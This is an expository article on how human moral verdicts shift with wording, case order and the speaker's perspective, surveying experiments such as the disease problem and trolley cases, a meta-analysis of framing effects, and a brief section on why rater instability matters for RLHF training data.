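# Instability of Human Moral Judgment: Framing, Order, Outcome and Hindsight Effects

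## What it means for a moral judgment to be unstable

A moral judgment is a person's verdict that an act was right, wrong, permissible, blameworthy or better than another, or that a policy is fair or unfair. It is unstable if it would have been different even though nothing morally relevant had changed. Psychologists have found that moral judgments change with the wording of a case, the case that came before it and how events happened to turn out, none of which seems morally relevant.

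*All's fair in taxation* (Kuehnhanss and Heyndels, 2018) reports an experiment on wording with 608 local politicians in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The politicians had to say how many extra euros per month the state should give a couple for a first child, at three levels of income. One randomly chosen group said how much more a couple with a first child should receive than a couple without children. The other group said how much less a couple without children should receive than a couple with a first child. Both questions concern the same gap between the two couples.

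The wording nearly reversed the answers. According to *When Fair Isn't Fair*, a summary of the study from FREE Policy Briefs, the politicians who read "more" gave an average of €330 for the child to a couple living on €2,000 a month and €132 to a couple living on €6,000. Those who read "less" gave the poorer couple €178 and the richer one €368. A town council that wanted to be fair to poor parents could end up with either schedule, depending on which word its form used.

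The idea for the experiment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who tried it on his students. According to *Framing and Taxation* (McCaffery and Baron, 2003), the students objected to a tax deduction for children that was larger for the rich than for the poor. Schelling then pointed out that the tax code could instead take a couple with children as its starting point and charge childless couples a fee, and he asked whether poor childless couples should pay as large a fee as rich ones. The students objected to that too, without noticing that a larger fee for the childless rich is a larger reward for the rich who have children. McCaffery and Baron's explanation is that people hold several attractive principles at once (help children, avoid penalties, let the rich pay more) and apply whichever one the wording makes most salient.

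### Vignettes and the trolley cases

Most experiments in this field use vignettes, short written cases that participants judge by picking an answer or marking a scale. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) describes one that Haidt and Baron used in the 1990s. Nick is selling a car from a model year in which a third of the cars develop a known defect at 50,000 miles. Kathy, the buyer, asks which year had the defect, and Nick names a different one. Participants rate what he did on a scale from morally neutral to the most immoral thing a person could do. Vignettes let an experimenter change one phrase and leave the rest alone, but many of them describe dilemmas that are far from ordinary life and hard to settle. Demaree-Cotton expects people to hold weaker convictions about such dilemmas and so to change their judgments more easily.

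Two vignettes recur in this research. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and pulling a lever will send it down a side track where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, but people judge them differently. In a small experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, whose figures Demaree-Cotton tabulates, 94% of the participants who judged Switch first found it acceptable to turn the trolley, while 48% of those who judged a version of Footbridge first found the push acceptable.

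That gap is not instability, because pushing a man to his death differs from pulling a lever in ways that many people, including many moral philosophers, think important. A person can accept one and reject the other without contradiction. To find instability, the experimenter has to keep the facts fixed.

### Finding an error without knowing the answer

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied the wording of the trolley problem. Participants were more likely to agree with pulling the lever in Switch when the text described saving the five than when it described killing the one, although everybody understood that five would live and one would die. This is a framing effect, a change in verdict caused by describing the same facts in different words. Demaree-Cotton and some others also use "framing" for the effect of the cases a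 person judged earlier, which is more commonly called an order effect. Petrinovich and O'Neill add that their effects were not always large and did not always appear.

We can see that something has gone wrong here without knowing whether one ought to pull the lever. Demaree-Cotton's reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Whoever calls an act wrong is committed to calling it wrong in every case that is the same in all morally relevant respects. Someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley cannot think it fine on hearing the story again in a Scottish accent.
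2. The choice between "save five" and "kill one" is as irrelevant as the accent, because both phrases describe the same event.
3. So a person who says "wrong" after reading one phrase, and would have said "not wrong" after reading the other, has two verdicts that cannot both be correct.

A moral verdict commits a person to the same verdict on equivalent cases. Without that commitment, "wrong in the kill version" and "not wrong in the save version" would not contradict each other.

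This invariance test shows that there is an error but not which verdict is mistaken. It also misses consistent errors, since a person who gives the same wrong answer to both versions passes, so it gives only a lower limit on error. Philosophers who deny that moral claims are true or false can still use the test, because they can reject a way of forming verdicts that depends on accent or phrasing without having to call its results false. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used this kind of evidence to make a general argument that moral intuitions are unreliable, which Demaree-Cotton disputes.

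Step 2 is the weak point, because deciding that two versions differ in nothing that matters is itself a moral judgment. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that calling a factor irrelevant already means accepting part of a moral theory, but adds that some factors look irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. Accent is surely one, but other cases are less clear. In an experiment by Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 65% of participants called it permissible to kill one and save five in Switch if the person at the lever was "you", and 90% if it was "John". Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton does not, because readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities, and about what the act would do to them, but none of this about John. If she is right, the participants made no error in judging the two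 cases differently.

It is harder still to say whether results are irrelevant to a moral verdict. Suppose two drivers are equally careless and one of them hits a child. Philosophers have never agreed on whether this kind of luck can make a person more blameworthy. If it can, different verdicts on the two drivers are correct. Some argue that even plain rewording can be relevant, because two phrases with the same literal content may still convey different information. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) concludes, rightly it seems, that psychology can show that verdicts are unreliable only so far as they respond to factors that both sides of the dispute agree are irrelevant.

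### Two kinds of experiment

Each Flemish politician saw only one wording, so the results do not show that any individual politician gave contradictory answers. The study used a between-subjects design, in which experimenters randomly assign people to groups, show each group one version and compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment was random, a difference between groups that is too large to be due to chance has to come from the wording.

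Such a design cannot show how many people would have changed their answer. Demaree-Cotton imagines an experiment in which 90% of one group and 20% of the other call an act right, and infers that 70 people in 100 would have answered differently under the other wording. But 70 is the minimum, and it is the true figure only if nobody would have switched in the opposite direction. If some would have, the number could be as high as 90. Likewise, two groups with identical percentages might contain nobody who would have changed their answer, or many people whose changes cancel out. McDonald and colleagues raise a related objection to her inference, that a difference between groups is not the probability that the wording determined a given person's verdict.

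In a within-subject design, each person judges all the versions, so researchers can see which individuals contradict themselves. McCaffery and Baron tested Schelling's question this way. Forty-nine online volunteers worked through 32 screens in random order. Each screen gave the taxes of one household earning $25,000 and one earning $100,000, and described the tax difference due to children or marriage as either a bonus or a surcharge. The sums due were the same under both labels. The volunteers tended to find that the bonuses gave the rich too much and that the surcharges took too little from them. On the screens about children in one-earner couples, 19 people reversed their judgment in that direction and one did so in the other.

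Some people do contradict themselves on identical taxes, but 29 of the 49 respondents did not flip, and a small, self-selected web sample is weak evidence about taxpayers in general. McCaffery and Baron also note that Traub, who surveyed 219 employees of German firms in 1999, rejected Schelling's hypothesis.

Within-subject designs have a drawback too, because a participant who notices that two cases are the same may answer the second to match the first, which hides the effect. This may be why such designs are uncommon. Of the 109 articles on positive and negative wording that McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 used between-subjects designs and 19 used within-subject designs. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects designs alone cannot give an accurate estimate of the extent of framing effects. They also write that all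 earlier work on moral framing used between-subjects designs. Sinnott-Armstrong is an author of both papers, and this claim is hard to reconcile with the 19 within-subject articles.

### How large is an effect?

Experimenters use different scales, so they need a common unit to compare results. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose two groups rate the wrongness of an act from 1 to 7. The first group averages 4.0, and the second, which read a harsher wording, averages 4.8. If the standard deviation in each group is 1.6, d is 0.8 divided by 1.6, or 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the second group rate the act above the first group's average, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

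McDonald and colleagues found the same effect size, a d of 0.50, when they pooled the between-subjects experiments in their collection. The figure fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals publishing positive results more readily than null ones. On the seven-point scale above, 0.22 is a shift of about a third of a point. The value of d does not show how many people crossed from "permissible" to "wrong". A shift from 5.4 to 6.2 gives the same d as a shift from 3.6 to 4.4 if the spread of ratings is the same, but in the first case most people may have thought the act wrong all along.

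### Bias and noise

The politicians' answers show bias, which is error that pushes many judges in the same direction. The second wording raised the average for the richer couple by €236, though the invariance test does not show whether the first wording, the second, or both are misleading. Asking ten thousand politicians would not have removed the bias, because the wording would have shifted the additional answers in the same direction.

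Noise is scatter in verdicts on the same case, between judges or within one judge over time. Suppose ten people rate Nick's lie today and again next week, and five move up a point while five move down, none for a reason they could name. The average stays the same even though every rating has changed. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent judges, so the average of 100 judges has a tenth of the random error of a single judge's verdict.

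The same cause can produce either bias or scatter. If every judge reads "how much less", the wording biases their judgments. If each judge reads one of the two wordings at random, the difference in wording adds scatter, and the average falls somewhere between €132 and €368, depending on how many judges read each one.

Calling an unstable judgment an error also assumes that the judge already has a settled verdict, which may not be true. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports moral judgments that reversed completely when researchers changed only the task used to elicit them, and takes this to support the view that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot. For such judgments, there would be no earlier opinion to recover by asking more carefully.

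### Why this bears on AI

Nobody has written down a full standard of good conduct for AI systems, so developers rely on people recognizing it when they see it. In a preference comparison, a rater looks at two outputs of an AI system and chooses the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on many such comparisons to predict which outputs people will prefer, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well on the reward model. The raters' choices are verdicts like the politicians' and the students'. Raters read particular wording, in a particular order, next to one particular alternative, so the training data reflects both what they value and anything else that influenced their choices.

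## How wording changes the verdict

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known experiment on wording in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two public health programs. One group of 152 students chose between programs A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D.

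| Program | Description | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | A one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | A one-in-three chance that nobody will die, and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same program. B and D are the same gamble. The sure program and the gamble also save the same number of people on average, because a third of 600 is 200, so the students could not choose between them by counting lives. Most of the first group chose the sure program, while most of the second group chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They compare it to the way two mountains can switch which one looks taller when the viewer moves.

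Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. The step from winning $10 to winning $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same goes for losses. The wording "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while "400 people will die" encourages them to start from everyone being alive and count the dead as losses.

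To see how this produces the reversal, suppose the felt value of saving lives grows with the square root of their number. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1. Saving 600 is worth 24.5, and a one-in-three chance of doing so is worth a third of that, or 8.2, so the sure program looks better. If the same curve applies to deaths, 400 certain deaths weigh 20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths weighs only 16.3, so the gamble looks better. People who value lives this way avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses. According to prospect theory, people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. This makes the chance of saving everyone less attractive in the first problem and the chance of losing everyone less frightening in the second.

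### "Kill" and "save"

The trolley cases show that wording can matter even when the choice involves no gamble. Petrinovich and O'Neill used "save" and "kill" wordings for a set of life-and-death dilemmas and found that the wording strongly influenced the answers. In Switch, participants were more willing to pull the lever under the "save" wording than under the "kill" wording.

Attitudes to risk cannot explain this, because the outcome in Switch is certain. Prospect theory also holds that people respond more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, which might help explain the result, since "kill one" presents the act as a loss. McCaffery and Baron's explanation of the tax answers would also fit. Most people think both that one should not kill and that one should rescue people in danger, and each wording brings one of these principles to mind. On that account, the participants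 understood the case but had no settled way of ranking the two principles when they conflicted.

### Pooling the experiments

Researchers have since repeated the disease problem many times. McDonald and colleagues searched for every published experiment that described a moral scenario both positively and negatively, with the same expected value either way. They screened 3,613 articles and kept 109, which contributed 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average effect in between-subjects designs was the d of 0.50 given earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.57 (roughly, the range of averages that fit the data).

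The first result was unusually large. The gap between 72% and 22% corresponds to a d of about 1.2 on a common conversion. Across 116 effect sizes for the identically worded problem, the average d was 0.55, equivalent to a gap of roughly 62% to 38% if opinion were evenly divided overall.

Those 116 make up nearly half of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario. Another 91 came from modified versions of the disease problem, such as ones with a different catastrophe or number of lives. Only 36 came from other scenarios, including the trolley cases. The average for all scenarios other than the original was 0.46, significantly lower than the original's 0.55. In a direct comparison, the modified versions had nearly the same effect as the original (0.53 against 0.54), so the drop has to come from the remaining 36. If every effect size counted equally, the average of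 those 36 would be about 0.28. This calculation is crude because the pooled averages give more weight to more precise studies, but it suggests that 0.50 describes the disease problem better than it describes moral judgment in general.

Whether the disease problem asks for a moral judgment is also debatable. McDonald and colleagues excluded studies that asked for a preference instead of a moral judgment, but Tversky and Kahneman asked which program people would "favor". Deciding who lives is a moral matter, yet a person can favor one program without thinking it wrong to choose the other.

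The effect of wording did not differ significantly between life-and-death cases and the rest. It averaged 0.51 across the 214 effect sizes where lives were at stake and 0.43 across the 25 where they were not (p = 0.154). With only 25 effect sizes in the second group, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. Students were about as susceptible as other people, and online experiments gave almost exactly the same average as in-person ones.

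Results varied widely around the average. McDonald and colleagues estimate that about 80% of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, about a third of them lie outside the range from 0.18 to 0.82, and a few run in the opposite direction. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how much a particular change of wording will move people's verdicts.

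### Correcting for unpublished experiments

McDonald and colleagues used a funnel plot to check whether journals favored positive results. Each dot on the plot is one result, placed horizontally by effect size and vertically by precision, with the largest studies at the top. Small studies miss the true value by more than large ones, but they should miss equally often in both directions. If journals published everything, the dots would spread out evenly toward the bottom, forming an upside-down funnel.

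The lower left of McDonald and colleagues' plot was nearly empty because few small studies reported small effects, though many reported large ones. Many results also clustered right at the threshold for statistical significance, which would be very unlikely by chance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected results that fell short of the threshold, or that researchers adjusted their analyses, knowingly or not, until their results reached it. Egger's test, which checks whether imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, confirmed that the plot was lopsided (p < 0.0001).

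They used a method called "trim and fill" to estimate what the average would have been without this bias.

1. Remove the most extreme results on the crowded side until the remaining dots are symmetrical, and take the center of those dots as the new estimate.
2. Put the removed results back, and add an invented mirror image of each on the other side of the center.
3. Average the real and the invented results together.

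If the center is 0.22, for instance, a small study with a d of 1.0 is matched with an invented result of −0.56. McDonald and colleagues had to add 93 invented results to the 243 real ones, which produced the corrected average of 0.22 given earlier, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

The correction assumes that the missing studies mirror the published ones, which nobody can check. Small studies might have larger effects for reasons other than missing studies, such as a more blatant change of wording, in which case the method corrects too much. It could also correct too little if researchers inflated the results of large studies as well. The narrow confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty. We can be fairly confident that the true average is below 0.50, but much less confident that it is 0.22.

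### Whether individuals contradict themselves

Only within-subject experiments, in which each person judges both versions, can show whether a change in wording moves everybody a little or a minority a lot. The within-subject experiments that McDonald and colleagues found had an average d of 0.67. This d is on a different scale from the between-subject d, because researchers divide the average change by the spread of the individual changes instead of the spread of the ratings. The 0.67 therefore does not mean that people are more susceptible when they see both versions.

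Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a within-subject study of four types of moral framing effects. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This is a narrower claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's general argument, which is about moral intuitions as a whole.

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which 1,313 people each judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, 62% of the 6,565 pairs of answers were inconsistent. The study counted any difference as an inconsistency, even one between adjacent points on the scale. The average gap was about one point across all pairs, or 1.7 points among the inconsistent pairs. Some of the inconsistency must also be noise, so 62% is an upper limit on how often the difference between the two cases caused it.

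### "You" and "Jim"

The verdict also depends on whether a story is about the reader or somebody else. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, used a well-known philosophical example in which a botanist wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers the visitor the "privilege" of shooting one captive. If the visitor does so, the others go free, and if not, the soldiers kill all twenty. The visitor was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. Participants said whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot.

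Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said yes about themselves and 53% said yes about Jim. Among 62 professional philosophers, the difference was reversed, with 36% saying yes about themselves and 9% about Jim. The same reversal occurred with Switch. Nadelhoffer and Feltz's undergraduates were more willing to let John pull the lever than to do it themselves, but when Tobia and colleagues gave the case to 49 philosophers, 89% called the act permissible for "you" and 64% for "John". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) also found no sign that academic expertise reduces framing effects on the cases they tested.

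Perhaps only 20 to 30 people read each version, so the percentages could be quite inaccurate. The shifts in opposite directions are also hard to explain by a single bias that everybody shares. But the differences were statistically significant in both experiments, and the philosophers' judgments shifted in the same direction each time.

Demaree-Cotton objected that "you" and "John" are different people, about whom the reader knows different things. Tobia and colleagues answer that hardly any moral theory permits an act for you alone. They concede that the change of person, though irrelevant in itself, might go together with something relevant. Philosophers might think, for example, that they would act from better motives than an ordinary person like Jim. To defend the philosophers' answers this way, someone would have to show that philosophers do believe this and that the belief is true.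 Tobia and colleagues doubt that it is true, because earlier research had found that ethicists behave no better than other philosophers.

This requirement seems too strict. If a philosopher judges Jim harshly because she wrongly thinks his motives are worse than hers, she is mistaken about Jim but has not given contradictory verdicts on the same facts. The invariance test requires the reader to understand both versions as describing the same situation. But a reader fills in "you" with everything she knows about herself, and the experimenter cannot hold that fixed. So the experiments show that the choice of person affects the answers, but they are weaker evidence of error than the "kill" and "save" experiments, in which the reader judges the same person doing the same thing.

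### Other words for "wrong"

Researchers also vary the moral word in their questions, often without intending a difference in meaning. Some ask whether an act is wrong, and others whether it is forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy. In a 2010 experiment, O'Hara and colleagues randomly assigned 740 American adults one of these four words, with or without "morally" in front, and had them judge 15 vignettes on a nine-point scale of disapproval. The averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" made people slightly more lenient. The choice among the four words had its clearest effect on judgments of taboo acts without victims, such as incest between consenting adults, and disgusting ones, such as sloppy eating. Even then, it changed how strongly people condemned the acts, but not whether they condemned them. O'Hara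 and colleagues concluded that such differences do not undermine research on moral judgment.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, object that small effects can still be meaningful, and that participants who saw every vignette, with the groups of vignettes in a fixed order, may have guessed the purpose. In their own test, 660 people judged the same small transgressions, each of which prevented a greater harm, with six different questions. People judged an act more harshly when asked whether the agent "should" do it, or whether it was the "best action", than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that "should" and "best" draw attention to the calculating side of the act, and that people condemn it more to avoid looking cold.

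A simpler explanation is that an act can be less than the best without being wrong, since a person may have several permissible options. Someone who answers "not the best" and "not wrong" about the same act is being consistent, so the invariance test does not apply. The finding is also weaker than it looks, because when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal grouped the answers by dilemma instead of by participant, the best-fitting statistical model did not include the choice of word.

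The law had a clearer effect. Average condemnation on the seven-point scale was 3.35 when participants read that the act was legal, 3.90 when the law was not mentioned, and 4.37 when they read that the act carried a four-year prison sentence. This pattern held for all six questions, but the effect was nearly twice as large for "impermissible" as for any other word. So people asked whether an act is "permissible" may be answering partly about whether it is legal.

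### Whether both wordings give the same information

Responding differently to "saved" and "die" counts as an error only if the two descriptions are equivalent. McDonald and colleagues cite Sher and McKenzie (2006) and Mandel (2014), among others, for the objection that the descriptions may convey different information.

The description of program A, "200 people will be saved," leaves out the other 400. In ordinary speech a number is often a minimum, and someone who says she has $20 for the taxi may have $25. A reader might therefore expect at least 200 people to be saved under program A and at least 400 to die under program C. On this reading A is better than the gamble and C is worse, so the majority in each group chose sensibly. The gambles are not ambiguous in this way, because both of their outcomes cover all 600 people.

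A speaker's choice of words can also give listeners information beyond the literal statement, which Sher and McKenzie call information leakage. A surgeon who mentions that 10% of patients die may be warning that this rate is high, while one who mentions that 90% survive may be reassuring the patient. Patients who react differently to the two surgeons are responding to this extra information.

Trolley cases provide some evidence that supplying missing information changes people's moral judgments. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes a study in which Kusev and colleagues had people choose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. Earlier versions had asked for a yes or no to only one of these options. People were more willing to sacrifice the one workman when the text spelled out both options.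 Some of the reluctance in other trolley experiments may therefore come from one-sided descriptions.

But missing information cannot explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results. In a less famous version of the epidemic problem, people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. Other respondents were told that there was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and that lives were at risk only if it did. If so, one program would lose 75 lives for certain, and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall probabilities were therefore still 10% and 8%. Yet most of these respondents preferred the second program, as most people do when choosing between a certain loss of 75 lives and an 80% chance of losing 100. Both versions give the outcomes as lives lost, so a switch from "saved" to "die" cannot explain the difference, and readers could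 take the numbers as minimums equally in both.

Tversky and Kahneman posed a similar pair of gambling problems, in which one participant in ten played for real money. In one, 42% of participants chose a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $45. The other offered the same overall probabilities in two stages, so that the $30 looked certain once a player reached the second stage, and 74% chose the $30.

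The objection therefore probably explains part of the effect in the disease problem, but people also respond to wording when the information is the same. McDonald and colleagues reply that the question has to be settled case by case and does not change their estimates of effect size. They are right, but the objection does affect what the estimates mean. They required the two descriptions to have equal expected value, which does not establish that readers understood them in the same way, and 207 of the 243 effect sizes come from the disease problem or a variant of it.

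Even where the objection succeeds, it shows that the reader was reasonable without showing that the answer was correct. The experimenters assigned the wordings at random, so the choice of "saved" or "die" gave no information about the disease. A student who inferred that program A would save more than 200 people interpreted the sentence reasonably, but she was judging a better program than the one on offer.

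## How order and comparison change the verdict

### Footbridge first, Switch first

Verdicts also depend on which cases a person has just judged. Judging Footbridge first makes people harsher on Switch, but judging Switch first hardly affects their verdict on Footbridge. In a small experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, acceptance of turning the trolley was 94% when Switch came first and 78% when it came second, while acceptance of the push was almost the same in both orders.

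In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) found the same pattern in several older experiments, some by researchers studying something else. In one of Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiments, participants rated their agreement with turning the trolley on a scale from −5 to +5. The average was 2.9 when they read Switch first and 1.5 when Switch followed two medical cases in which saving five dying people meant killing a healthy one. The medical cases received nearly the same ratings in both orders.

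Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to produce a stronger effect. They recruited 50 people through a psychology department in Göttingen and had them judge five versions of a story about a runaway train heading for three workers. In each version, a railway employee could save the three only by doing something that killed one other person. Footbridge and Switch were at opposite ends of the series, and the three cases between them (Trap, Redirect and Run Over) changed the story a little at a time. Half the participants started with Switch and half with Footbridge. They rated from 1 to 6 whether the employee should act, and ratings of 3 or less counted as disagreement. A separate group of 100 students had each judged just one case.

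| Case | Disagreed, judging only this case (20 people each) | Disagreed, starting with Switch (25 people) | Disagreed, starting with Footbridge (25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Trap | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| Redirect | 30% | 40% | 72% |
| Run Over | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Switch | 15% | 32% | 68% |

Most people who started with Switch thought that Karl should turn the train, while most who started with Footbridge thought that he should not. According to Wiegmann and colleagues, earlier experiments had made Switch seem less acceptable but had not reversed the average verdict. They think the reversal happened because the small steps between cases made it hard to see any one case as fundamentally different from the one before. They did not test this explanation by varying the size of the steps.

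With 25 people per group, the difference between 32% and 68% is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 62 percentage points. The groups in the first two columns had judged nothing before Switch, so their answers should have been about the same, but 15% disagreed in one group and 32% in the other, a gap that may be due to chance.

The effect arose because people who began by disapproving changed their verdict less often than people who began by approving. Of the 20 people who first rejected the push, only three had switched to approval by the end of the series. In the other group, 17 people first approved of turning the train, and 11 of them had switched to disapproval by the time they reached Footbridge.

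A much larger experiment also found that order affects Switch more than Footbridge, but it found some effect on both. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) had nearly 1,400 academics rate the two cases from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62). Footbridge averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second (d = 0.18). An experiment with 50 people could easily miss a difference that small, so the identical Footbridge averages that Wiegmann and colleagues found do not show that order has no effect on Footbridge.

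### Why the harsher verdict carries over

A wish to be consistent does not explain this order effect on its own. Someone who has just condemned one way of killing one person to save several may feel that she has to condemn the next. But the same wish would also lead people who have approved of turning the trolley to approve of the push, and most of them do not.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. For example, parents explain why a child may not play with knives, but not why the child may breathe. A participant who first rejects the push may therefore form a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply it to Switch, where it also forbids turning the trolley. A participant who first approves of turning the trolley may never form a rule, so she has none to apply to the push.

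Another explanation is emotion. Using brain imaging, Joshua Greene and his collaborators found that cases like Footbridge activate regions associated with emotion more than cases like Switch do. Lanteri and colleagues proposed that this emotion makes the verdict on Footbridge firm and also affects later reasoning, while calm reasoning about Switch does not change the emotion. Wiegmann and colleagues think both explanations could be right, since a rule might carry over only if some feeling supports it, but they say their data cannot settle the matter.

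One of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's comparisons is some evidence against the simplest form of the emotional account. Half of their participants read a version of Footbridge in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, so nobody touches him. Participants rated this less harshly than the push, but the order effect was about as strong. The share who gave the trapdoor case and Switch the same rating was 46% when Switch came first and 70% when it came second. With the push, the figures were 24% and 45%. If the horror of laying hands on someone drove the effect, the trapdoor should have weakened it. But dropping a man to his death may still be upsetting enough to produce the effect, and the experiment did not measure emotions.

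Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, explain the asymmetry by the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, turning the trolley saves the five by one causal path and kills the one by another. Footbridge has a single path, because the push harms the man and his body then stops the trolley. Judging Footbridge first draws attention to the link between the act and the victim's death, so people notice the similar link in Switch and judge the act more harshly. Judging Switch first draws attention to the path from the act to the rescue. Footbridge has no such path that avoids the victim, so the favorable verdict does not carry over. The theory also requires that people would ordinarily judge the two cases differently, since otherwise there would be no difference in judgment to transfer. Unlike an account based on emotion, it makes predictions about dilemmas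 that involve no violence, and Wiegmann and Waldmann tested it in five experiments with dilemmas from different domains.

### Whether the first case is evidence

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, deny that the order of the cases is as irrelevant as the accent of the person telling them, though it might seem so on any of these accounts. They distinguish two things that researchers call order effects. In a "genuine ordering effect", people who have seen all the same cases reach different verdicts because they saw them in a different order. In an "updating effect", people give a verdict after each case, and an earlier case changes a later verdict. Most of the trolley experiments measure updating effects, because a participant who starts with Switch rates it before hearing about Footbridge.

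An updating effect is not in itself a reason to distrust a verdict, because the person may have learned something from the earlier case. A student who thinks that one should always save the larger number may drop that principle after hearing about a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save several others with his organs, and then look at Switch differently. Philosophers present counterexamples to prompt this kind of revision. Horne and Livengood add that memory, perception and testimony are also sensitive to order. If sensitivity to order were enough to discredit a way of forming judgments, we would have to stop trusting these as well.

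This is a good objection to treating every order effect as an error. But learning would justify the different verdicts on Switch only if the people who judged it first would have revised their verdicts after reading Footbridge. In the experiments above, the researchers did not ask them whether they would. The learning account is also less plausible for people who have known both cases for years, because it is hard to say what they would learn from reading them again. That is one reason experiments on philosophers matter here.

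### Philosophers

Some philosophers accept that ordinary people's verdicts are unstable but deny that this is a problem for moral philosophy because, they argue, it relies on the verdicts of people trained to think about such cases. As Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains, this "expertise defense" puts the burden of proof on the experimenters, who had tested almost only laypeople until the early 2010s. Tobia and colleagues point out that the defense works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less influenced by irrelevant factors.

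In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Among philosophers, 54% gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating when Switch came first, and 73% did when Footbridge came first. The corresponding figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for non-academics. They were 50% and 75% for philosophers with a doctorate and a competence or specialization in ethics, although there were only 91 of them. The groups also showed similar order effects on cases about moral luck and about the difference between acts and omissions.

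After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it. It is the standard philosophical reason for treating Footbridge as worse than Switch, because the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Footbridge first. The order of the moral luck cases seemed to add to the effect. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to judge the cases in each pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Even among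 ethics specialists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

Every philosopher had read all the cases by then, so this counts as a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's definition. Schwitzgebel's interpretation is that the order influenced many philosophers' verdicts and they then chose a principle that fitted, rather than deriving their verdicts from the principle. Laypeople's answers about the doctrine did not depend on the order in this way, perhaps because they did not see how the abstract question related to the trolley cases. If so, training made philosophers better at finding principles to support their verdicts without making the verdicts steadier.

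### Trying to make the effect go away

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment tested whether reflection would make experts less susceptible to order effects. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and were asked to use the time to think of arguments on both sides and of other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others and were less likely to give both cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54% of those who did not have to wait). But the order of the cases affected them just as much as it affected the others.

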